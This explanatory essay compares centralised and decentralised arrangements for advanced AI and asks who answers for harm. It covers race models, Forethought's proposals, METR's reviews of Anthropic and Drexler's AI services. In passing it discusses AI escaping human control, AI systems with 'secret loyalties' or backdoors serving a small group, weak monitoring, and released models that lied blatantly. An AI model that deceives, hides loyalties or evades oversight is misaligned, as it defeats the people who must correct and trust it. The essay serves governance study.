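# Centralised and decentralised designs for advanced AI, and who answers for what they do

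## What centralised, decentralised and accountable mean

Advanced AI could be one system under one authority, or many systems, run by different people and institutions, that check one another. The choice affects safety, cost, and whether anyone has to answer when an AI system does harm.

That last question has become practical because AI systems increasingly work as agents, which plan and take actions with tools as well as answering questions. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that agents sent 79% of its tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Use elsewhere may differ. Agents now buy things, send emails and run code. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that when one causes harm, investigators need to know which system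 acted and on whose authority.

### How the argument developed

The usual word for the centralised extreme, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI could reach such a position abruptly. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Hanson reasoned from economic history, in which most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders.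 Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI had no close precedent, and compared its scale only with the dawn of life. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) then proposed a system of AI services in place of one unified agent. In 2023 the novelist David Brin called for separately identifiable AIs that denounce one another's misdeeds, in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Since 2024 researchers have worked on ways to identify a particular agent and the party behind it, including Chan, Kolt and colleagues in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024).

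The numbers from 2008 deserve little weight now, because Hanson and Yudkowsky were comparing hand-coded programs with emulations of human brains, while today's leading systems are large networks trained on data. Whether one project could leave all the others behind is still an open question.

Bostrom's singleton is also a broader idea than a central AI system. A central system is an advanced AI that one authority trains, owns and controls, and that has no rival of similar strength. A singleton need not involve AI, so a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. Bostrom allows for a singleton that contains a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and even for one that arises when a single self-enforcing moral code spreads to everybody. A network of agents could therefore exist inside a singleton. Such a network consists of many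 AI agents, run by different people and institutions, that deal with and check one another. A central AI system that a parliament could still shut down would not itself be a singleton, because it could not prevent every threat to its supremacy.

### Four things that can be central or dispersed

People who call an AI system "centralised" may be talking about who trained and owns the model, who runs it, who makes its rules, or who oversees what it does.

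Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of learned parameters. Whoever owns the weights decides whether anyone else gets a copy. Running the model is a separate activity. Chan and colleagues call a setting centralised when organisations called deployers run AI systems for users, and decentralised when users run the systems themselves. Under their definition, a setting is still decentralised when the user runs the system on a rented cloud computer, although the cloud company can switch the machine off. Deployers can also form chains, in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to its own users.

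Rules for AI agents come from legislatures, developers' terms of use, and the agent's principal, which is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, a firm may forbid its agent to spend more than a set sum. Oversight means watching what agents do and stepping in when something goes wrong. Central rules are compatible with dispersed oversight, since one parliament can write a law that dozens of courts and inspectorates apply.

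The four don't always go together in practice. A centrally trained model can still act in dispersed ways. One company's model can run as millions of agents for principals who have never met, and some of those principals will be on opposite sides of the same deal. Chan and colleagues call a single running copy, with its own user and interaction history, an instance. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. Oversight can also be central while development is dispersed. A national medicines regulator supervises many competing drug makers, and an AI regulator could supervise many competing models in the same way.

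Much of the debate over nationalising AI companies is about which of the four the state should take over. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership because the models could then serve democratic values over corporate profits. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather the state be a referee than the main player, which would centralise the rules and leave ownership where it is. Public ownership would not settle who runs the model, since a government could own the weights and license a hundred firms to operate them.

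### Four arrangements

A single state project gathers nearly everything in one place. The best-known forecast of one is *The Project*, in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects the leading American laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the scare quotes are his) under the US government's leadership, with Congress paying trillions for chips and power. His argument is mostly about security, since he thinks a start-up cannot keep out a hostile state's spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises the same concern and notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has already formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any task humans routinely do.) Even a completed project of this kind might not make the whole system centralised. If China built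 one of similar strength, the world would contain two rival projects, each highly centralised, with no authority above them.

Today's arrangement is closer to a few companies hosting models. Each developer keeps the weights on servers that it controls or rents, and customers send requests to those servers. Training is concentrated and running the models is mostly concentrated too, but there are millions of principals.

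Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, already exist alongside hosted ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four open, with the open ones about four months behind on average. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the ranking and the estimate of the lag come from outside testers. The survey also found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data. Outsiders can therefore run and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so open weights decentralise the running of models far more than their training.

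In a market of specialised agents, general ability comes from trade and delegation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A writes up the result. None of them could have produced the report alone. Such a market can be less decentralised than it looks, since the agents may all be copies of one model, and the paper calls for a controlled environment with common rules around it.

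| Arrangement | Training and ownership | Running | Rules | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | One government and the laboratories it absorbs | The project itself | The same government | The same government, plus any court or legislature with access |
| A few companies with hosted models | A handful of companies | Those companies and their business customers | Terms of use and national law | Company monitoring, regulators, courts |
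| Open-weight models that anyone runs | A limited number of developers; anyone may hold a copy | Anyone with the hardware | National law, and licences that are hard to enforce | Mostly courts and regulators, after the event |
| Market of specialised agents | Many owners of agents, perhaps on few underlying models | Many companies | Shared protocols, market rules, national law | Trading partners, auditors, perhaps a market operator |

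Real cases mix these pure types. For example, a company can sell access to a hosted model and also release the weights of a smaller one.

### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, whereas today the authorities owe an account to citizens. The word has since gained so many good associations that it often means little more than decent behaviour. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. An AI company may be accountable in the first sense even if no such arrangement binds it.

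For comparing designs, the relevant sense of accountability is the mechanism, which Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relation as accountability.

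Scholars disagree most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He counts a wide range of consequences, including fines, vetoes and a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure still qualifies as a forum if parliament can act on the findings.

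Accountability requires more than transparency. A company that publishes every log of its agents' actions gives forums evidence, but it is accountable only if a particular forum examines the logs and can demand an explanation.

Control is broader than accountability. It includes orders, budgets and other ways of directing conduct in advance, whereas accountability concerns what an actor has already done. An operator who can stop an agent controls it, but that power does not oblige the operator to justify the agent's conduct to the people it harmed. Accountability can also affect conduct in advance, because actors who expect hard questions later tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand.

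Legal liability overlaps with accountability but is not the same thing. Courts are one kind of forum, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges work from detailed standards. But liability is a duty to pay or to accept a penalty. An insurer can settle a claim before anyone has explained anything, and under strict liability a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was. A disciplinary tribunal can also hold a doctor to account and take away the right to practise without making the doctor pay the patient.

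### Accountability close to the people affected

An actor can be accountable to a forum that is far from the people the actor harmed. A developer may answer to its shareholders, or to a ministry on another continent, while the patients or tenants whose cases its model handled have no say. Local accountability also requires the forum to be close to the people affected and able to impose consequences itself or start the process of imposing them.

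*Civic AI*, by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and the researcher Caroline Green, gives the fullest statement of the idea. Tang and Green want AI that answers to the people it affects, in the form of many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. Measured against Bovens's account, that list is mostly transparency and control. One of the project's six design principles adds the duty to explain, and *Civic AI* summarises that principle as who is accountable, with what authority, and what happens if they fail.

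Running a model locally does not automatically make it locally accountable. Tang (2026) describes using a model in mid-flight with no internet connection, on hardware that its users hold and can shut down. This shows that a capable system can work without anyone else's server, but it gives no forum to a third party whom such a system might injure. A remotely hosted model can be locally accountable to some degree if a town council can question the supplier in public and cancel the contract, though the council probably cannot make the developer retrain the model.

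### A wrong delivery

In an invented case, a hospital uses a purchasing agent that runs on a hosted model. Stocks of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, are low, so the agent sets out to buy 200 vials by the next morning. It asks a wholesaler's sales agent, which runs on a different developer's hosted model, to find the vials. It also asks a courier's dispatch agent, which runs on an open-weight model on the courier's own servers, to arrange collection and delivery. In the morning the hospital receives 200 vials of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine with a similar name. Staff miss the difference, and a patient gets the wrong drug and is harmed.

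Each company has its own records. The hospital's records show an order for hydralazine. The wholesaler's show that hydralazine was out of stock, that its agent offered a substitute, and that the hospital's agent accepted. The hospital can find no record of any acceptance. The courier's records show that it collected one sealed crate and delivered it on time.

The patient has dealt only with the hospital, so the hospital has to explain first, but it can describe only its own part. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. Here that would mean three named owners, and those at the hospital and the wholesaler would still disagree about whether the substitution had been agreed.

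Several forums could judge what happened. A civil court could hear the patient's claim, a medicines regulator could investigate the wholesaler, and a professional tribunal could examine the pharmacist who should have checked the crate. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums apply different standards to the same events and may well reach different verdicts.

The agents own nothing, so a person or a company has to pay any compensation. The patient may sue the hospital, which may seek the money from the wholesaler. The wholesaler may then blame the developer of its model and find that the developer's terms of use exclude the claim.

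If all three agents had been instances of a single state system, investigators would have known immediately who ran them and might have found all the records in one place. But the patient would have had difficulty finding a judge whom the state did not control.

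## One central system: the safety case and who could hold it to account

The case for building advanced AI in one place is mostly about preventing accidents. A project without rivals has less reason to hurry. Fewer people could take a catastrophic step, thieves have fewer places to break into, and inspectors have only one site to visit and one project to stop. A single authority can also order precautions that competitors would all welcome but will not adopt alone. Several of these arguments include simple arithmetic, which makes their assumptions easier to see.

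### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

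Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now win with a slightly more dangerous AI. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

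With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still face a 60% risk.

The same numbers show why a central authority might help. Two teams at full enmity each expect a payoff of 0.25 from the race. If both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that expects its rival to be careful does better still by being slightly less careful itself, so an agreement to take full precautions needs somebody to enforce it. One authority over both teams could order the precautions. It could use the same power to ban a dangerous use of AI or pause everyone's work for a few months.

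In the model, the risk for two teams at full enmity rises from 50% to 67% if they can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This is a problem for accountability, because the evidence an outside judge needs may also speed up a competitor.

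Extra teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The model's case for a central system follows partly from its assumptions. In the model, disasters happen only when teams skimp on precautions, and any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slower. A lone team would therefore never fail, but a real project with no rivals could take every precaution it knew of and still fail. A merger of American projects would also leave any Chinese project in the race, so n, the number of teams, might fall from five or six to two, and enmity between those two might be higher than it was among the American companies.

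### Counting the chances of disaster

More projects may mean more risk even if nobody races. If each of n projects independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five projects with a 5% risk each, the probability that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 22.6%. By this measure, a single project is safer only if its own risk is below 22.6%. It could be four times as dangerous as each of the five, with a 20% risk, and still be safer than the five together.

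The allowance shrinks if the projects' failures are not independent. Leading developers train similar kinds of network on overlapping data, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a flaw common to all five projects, and each has a further 1% chance of failing on its own. Each project's risk is still about 5%, but the combined risk is only 8.7%. If every failure came from a common flaw, the combined risk would be the same as the risk from one project.

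Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four projects have a risk of 1% and the fifth a risk of 21%, so that the average is still 5%. The combined risk rises slightly, to 24.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the careless project. The effect of centralising therefore depends on who ends up in charge. A central project run like the careful four would cut the risk to 1%, while one run like the fifth would have a risk of 21%, almost as much as all five together.

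The formula also assumes that one failure is enough to ruin everybody. Whether it is depends on how well the other AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and even people who accept the arithmetic disagree sharply about that.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, applied the same formula to errors of judgement. They imagine several agents who all want the common good, any of whom could act alone to take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the step's value with a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and the step is taken if the most optimistic agent favours it. In 1859, for example,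 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't, and rabbits soon became the country's most hated pest.

For AI, the step might be releasing a model's weights, or starting a training run that everyone else considers too dangerous. A single authority would remove the extra chances of error, but it would still have its own 16% chance of error and no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

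Bostrom and colleagues also offer remedies that don't change the number of actors. Agents can share their evidence, defer to the group, or set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. The curse also works in reverse. If any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides, as can happen when a permanent member of the UN Security Council uses its veto. Dispersed power can therefore block good actions as well as allow bad ones.

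### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison of the two designs is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "Western" mostly to mean American, and "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects, or shutting down all but the leader, so that one project does all the pre-training (the long first stage of training a model). This definition excludes strict regulation of several projects. One commenter objected that rules about who may train which models, and how, also amount to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar keep the narrower meaning because their main worry is sole control of the technology, which a licensing authority over five companies would not have.

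They expect one project to reduce racing less than it first appears. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals can also push one another towards safety by scrutinising each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. If merging all the American computing power gave the United States a bigger lead, it would have more room to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. A project founded to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause when pausing mattered most.

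A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start earlier, before its defences were ready. Some vulnerabilities also increase with the number of people and buildings. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of three laboratories with 100 staff each. If the government merged them and greatly increased their funding, the result might be one project with 1,000 staff, any of whom could leak or spy.

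A commenter illustrated the opposite view with numbers that they admitted were made up. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. If they had to split their effort among three companies, they might have a 33% chance against each, and so a 70% chance (1 − 0.67^3) of stealing at least one model. This calculation again assumes independence, and companies that rent from the same cloud provider may well fall to the same attack. Another commenter argued that overall security is only as good as the weakest project. The reply was that security needs to reach a sufficient standard, whether or not a single project would be more secure. Davidson and Hadshar expected that the US government could give two to five projects the second-highest level of protection on a common five-level scale, and perhaps the highest.

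A single project is probably easier to halt, because only a small group has to be persuaded that a pause is wise. A commenter who made this point conceded that a government closely overseeing several companies might be able to halt them all. A single project's researchers can also stop to investigate an early sign that a model is deceiving them without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

Davidson and Hadshar are least ambivalent about power. They expect a single project to amass more resources than any one of several would, sell less to the rest of the world, and work more closely with the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other projects. They find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They also think a good version of either design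 would be better than a bad version of the other, by a margin larger than the average difference between the two designs.

The strongest objection in the comments was that one failure is enough to cause disaster. The commenter compared each new project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs, and argued that attackers would beat equally well-resourced defenders if they tried to destroy humanity. On this view, a safe AI built three months before a dangerous one would not help much. Davidson and Hadshar replied that one good project could also rescue the rest. It might find a way to make AI reliably safe and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every developer changed course. They would rather have five projects of which two have solved the problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. Their reply depends on companies sharing valuable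 secrets or governments acting on the evidence, and the commenter doubted both.

Later events have given little support to the hope that customers will reward safety. The same commenter later pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, the commenter included, had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the two Forethought researchers agreed but changed their view only slightly, since a government project might be no better. Other conversations had also made this researcher more worried about racing, and they came to think that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

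The verdict also depends on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. A commenter pointed out that it hardly matters which humans hold power if the AI ends up holding it. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should therefore give more weight to care and less to checks on people. Davidson and Hadshar answered that such a person still has reason to hesitate about centralising, because it might make the race with China worse.

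Another commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the main effect of centralising, that it would greatly slow progress. The commenter's example was nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after funders concentrated on one kind of large reactor. Someone else replied that fusion was waiting for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have caused the centralisation. A slower project would benefit anyone who wants more time for safety research, but Davidson and Hadshar would rather slow down on purpose than through bureaucracy that also makes people less competent.

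They do not accept that one project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if revenues are more than double the cost of training, a second project can make money with half the market. Governments can take part through contracts and partnerships, as they do in defence, without owning the only developer.

### Who could judge the centre

A forum in Bovens's sense needs information, answers to its questions and the possibility of consequences. Removing rivals makes all three harder to get.

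Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a model is behaving suspiciously and a commercial reason to announce it, while judges and journalists usually have neither. If one project employed most of the experts and had the only model of its strength, a parliamentary committee would have to rely on the project's own staff to interpret its records. Staff can blow the whistle, but they depend on the project for their pay and perhaps for their security clearance.

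Customers impose consequences too, often without meaning to, when they leave a company because its model gets worse or its prices rise. A central project could imitate a market, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that the project wouldn't depend on this policy to survive, so its managers could reverse it. They could also sell a weaker model at a monopoly price and keep the best one for themselves.

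Forethought's gravest concern is a coup. Plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, whoever controlled them would need far fewer people. The plotters might not even have to give orders openly. Davidson and Hadshar use the term "secret loyalties" for hidden biases in AI systems towards their developers or a small group. A system with secret loyalties might give ministers sound advice on almost everything but slant it slightly when the group's interests were at stake, or it might contain a backdoor that only the group could use.

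Ordinary tests could easily miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances. With several projects, experts at one company can probe another company's model or compare its advice with their own model's. If there is only one project, nobody outside it has both a comparable system and the skill to use it. Competition does not protect completely, since a chief executive in a fierce race may find it easier to justify skipping the internal checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty. Developers have at least begun to consider the danger in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, although the company is judging its own staff.

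### Proposals for binding a central project

The centre's members might be able to check it even if rivals cannot. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project's governing board would decide what rules its AI follows. If AI then improved very quickly, the project might gain enough of an advantage to disarm other countries or stop them from building rival systems. It could then choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

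Forethought argues that anyone who takes this possibility seriously has more reason to want several governments in charge, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. The note proposes a coalition of democracies, partly because a world democracy would require the United States to give up too much. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

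Votes would be weighted, and each country's share would stay fixed during the interim arrangement. Under one country, one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote instead, a country could take over the project by multiplying its voters, since advanced AI may allow very fast population growth, including growth in digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares may become far out of proportion as populations change.

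A companion note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, sets out the details and includes a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that once ran international communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, a group that includes all the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and covers much of the supply chain for advanced chips. The project would hold a monopoly on training the most powerful models. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to release a model and which rules it must follow, would need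 two-thirds.

With these shares the United States would win every ordinary vote on its own. It could not pass a major decision alone, but it could block one, because the other members together would have 48%. The draft treaty counts enforcing the project's own rules as a major decision, so the other members could not penalise the United States without its consent. By Bovens's standard, they would be a weak forum for judging their most powerful member.

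For that reason, the physical safeguards matter more than the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights. A government that lost a vote could still threaten to switch the project off. But the switches also create a mirror image of the unilateralist's curse. If any of the nine founders could act alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of misreading a crisis and using its switch, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 37%. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owns.

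The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This would avoid fixing the constitution of a possible world government before anyone knows what it will govern. But the deadline would arrive when the project was at its strongest, and members would need a way to enforce it then.

People outside the coalition would have no guaranteed vote on how the project behaved. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that thought the project had broken the promise would have to complain to the project itself, whose members would also decide who is in good standing.

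Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting what a central project may do, for instance by forbidding it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. They had not seen a plan robust enough to rely on, and they ask what would make a very powerful project respect its limits. The international proposal's writer is also unsure, for reasons that include bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since drafting it.

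### Three attempts to hold a developer to account in 2026

Nobody can yet test these proposals on a real central system. But the leading developers already hold a lot of power, and three disputes and experiments involving Anthropic give some idea of how outside judges fare.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little danger. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They also called the report "far from adequate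 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Access has since improved. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR researchers in October. METR used extensive non-public data for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It would have been hard to establish that from Anthropic's public report alone.

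The public still could not see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is the problem from the race model, in which better information about a competitor makes everyone less careful. A central system without rivals would not have that reason for secrecy, though a state project would surely cite national security instead.

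METR's independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a government regulator has real power over a bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR can still damage a company's reputation, which Bovens would count as a consequence, and it has been willing to criticise. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported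 its conclusion.

Even a fully independent inspector would have no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, a gap Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Without the kind of accepted standards that auditors use to check a company's accounts, an AI evaluator mostly has to weigh ambiguous evidence, and readers who cannot see that evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Inspectors at a central project would be in the same position, with fewer outside experts to challenge them.

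The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than METR. Its trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elect a majority of the company's board. Ordinary shareholders have almost no control under the share structure described in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board seats the trustees elect. The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

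The trust is better placed than METR to impose consequences, since directors who ignore it can lose their seats. Those directors also give it a route to internal information. The trustees cannot hold stock, which makes them less dependent on the company's profits. But although the trust's power has no end date, it can be amended, so its strength depends on who can change the terms and how easily. The trust is also remote from anyone the models might harm. A patient hurt by an agent that ran on Anthropic's model, for example, would have no vote to elect or remove the trustees.

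The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves a forum that can impose much heavier sanctions. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

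*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

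The Pentagon was not an impartial judge, because it was the customer whose plans Anthropic wanted to limit. It could punish the company without showing that any model had harmed anyone. The courts were more independent of both sides, and they could make the government defend its reasons, even though they disagreed with each other about the answer. The dispute reached the courts because Anthropic was a separate company that could refuse a demand and hire lawyers. In a single state project, the people who objected to a use of the model would be government employees. A superior could overrule or dismiss them, and there would be no separate company to challenge the government in court.

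## Many systems that check one another

A central project lacks outsiders who have the skill to notice misconduct and a reason to report it, and supporters of a network of agents hope that the network will supply them. Four separate arguments lead people to favour such a network, or at least expect one, but they do not all support the same conclusion. Mutual checking depends on the agents making different mistakes, which today's models do less often than one might expect.

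### Powerful services without one powerful agent

Older writing about superintelligence usually described a single agent with its own goals that rewrote itself to become more intelligent. Drexler started instead from the way people build AI. Research and development consists of tasks, such as designing, training and testing a network, and separate AI systems can take over those tasks one at a time. Development then speeds up without any one system improving itself. Eventually, AI systems can together provide services for almost any job, including developing new services.

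Each service is bounded, with a set task and limited resources. A translation system could surpass every human translator and draw on vast knowledge of the world, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. People could combine many such services for a large project, such as a space transport system, so an agent with open-ended goals would add little. Humans could set the objectives of basic AI research and monitor its results without approving every step, so oversight need not slow the research.

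Drexler does not think this would make AI safe. Services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, help criminals, or please customers while harming them. A group of connected services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

Ngo (2019) set out the main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, after several conversations with Drexler. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly. Ngo's own example was writing his comments, which required him to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He could not see how several services would share that work. A coordinator that could combine services for any new task would also need broad knowledge and long-range plans, which would make it much like the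 agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Companies would have a motive to build such a coordinator, because once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, involving the executive only causes delay.

Current practice supports Ngo on one point, since developers now make most AI services by adapting a few large general models rather than training a new system for each task. These services can still have narrow permissions, but they inherit the faults of the model they are built on.

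Drexler argues for dividing the work, which doesn't require dividing the ownership. Even if he is right, a single state project could run ten thousand bounded services.

### General ability from many agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind predict that general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents, which they call patchwork AGI. The group would divide work among its agents, as in the earlier financial report example, but for almost every kind of task. Common protocols that let agents find and hire one another could therefore matter as much as better agents. The change might be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinator. People might not notice at the time, because most tests examine one system. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

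This is mainly a forecast, and a network that arises by itself could be dangerous. But they see a possible advantage in that outsiders can observe and regulate dealings between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one large model. Their proposed market safeguards are based on this.

The forecast rests partly on the limits of single models. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model or agent came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours of human work. The second claim is out of date, because the strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A weaker form of the first claim still holds, since these models fail at many jobs that professionals do routinely, but the gap that a patchwork would fill is shrinking.

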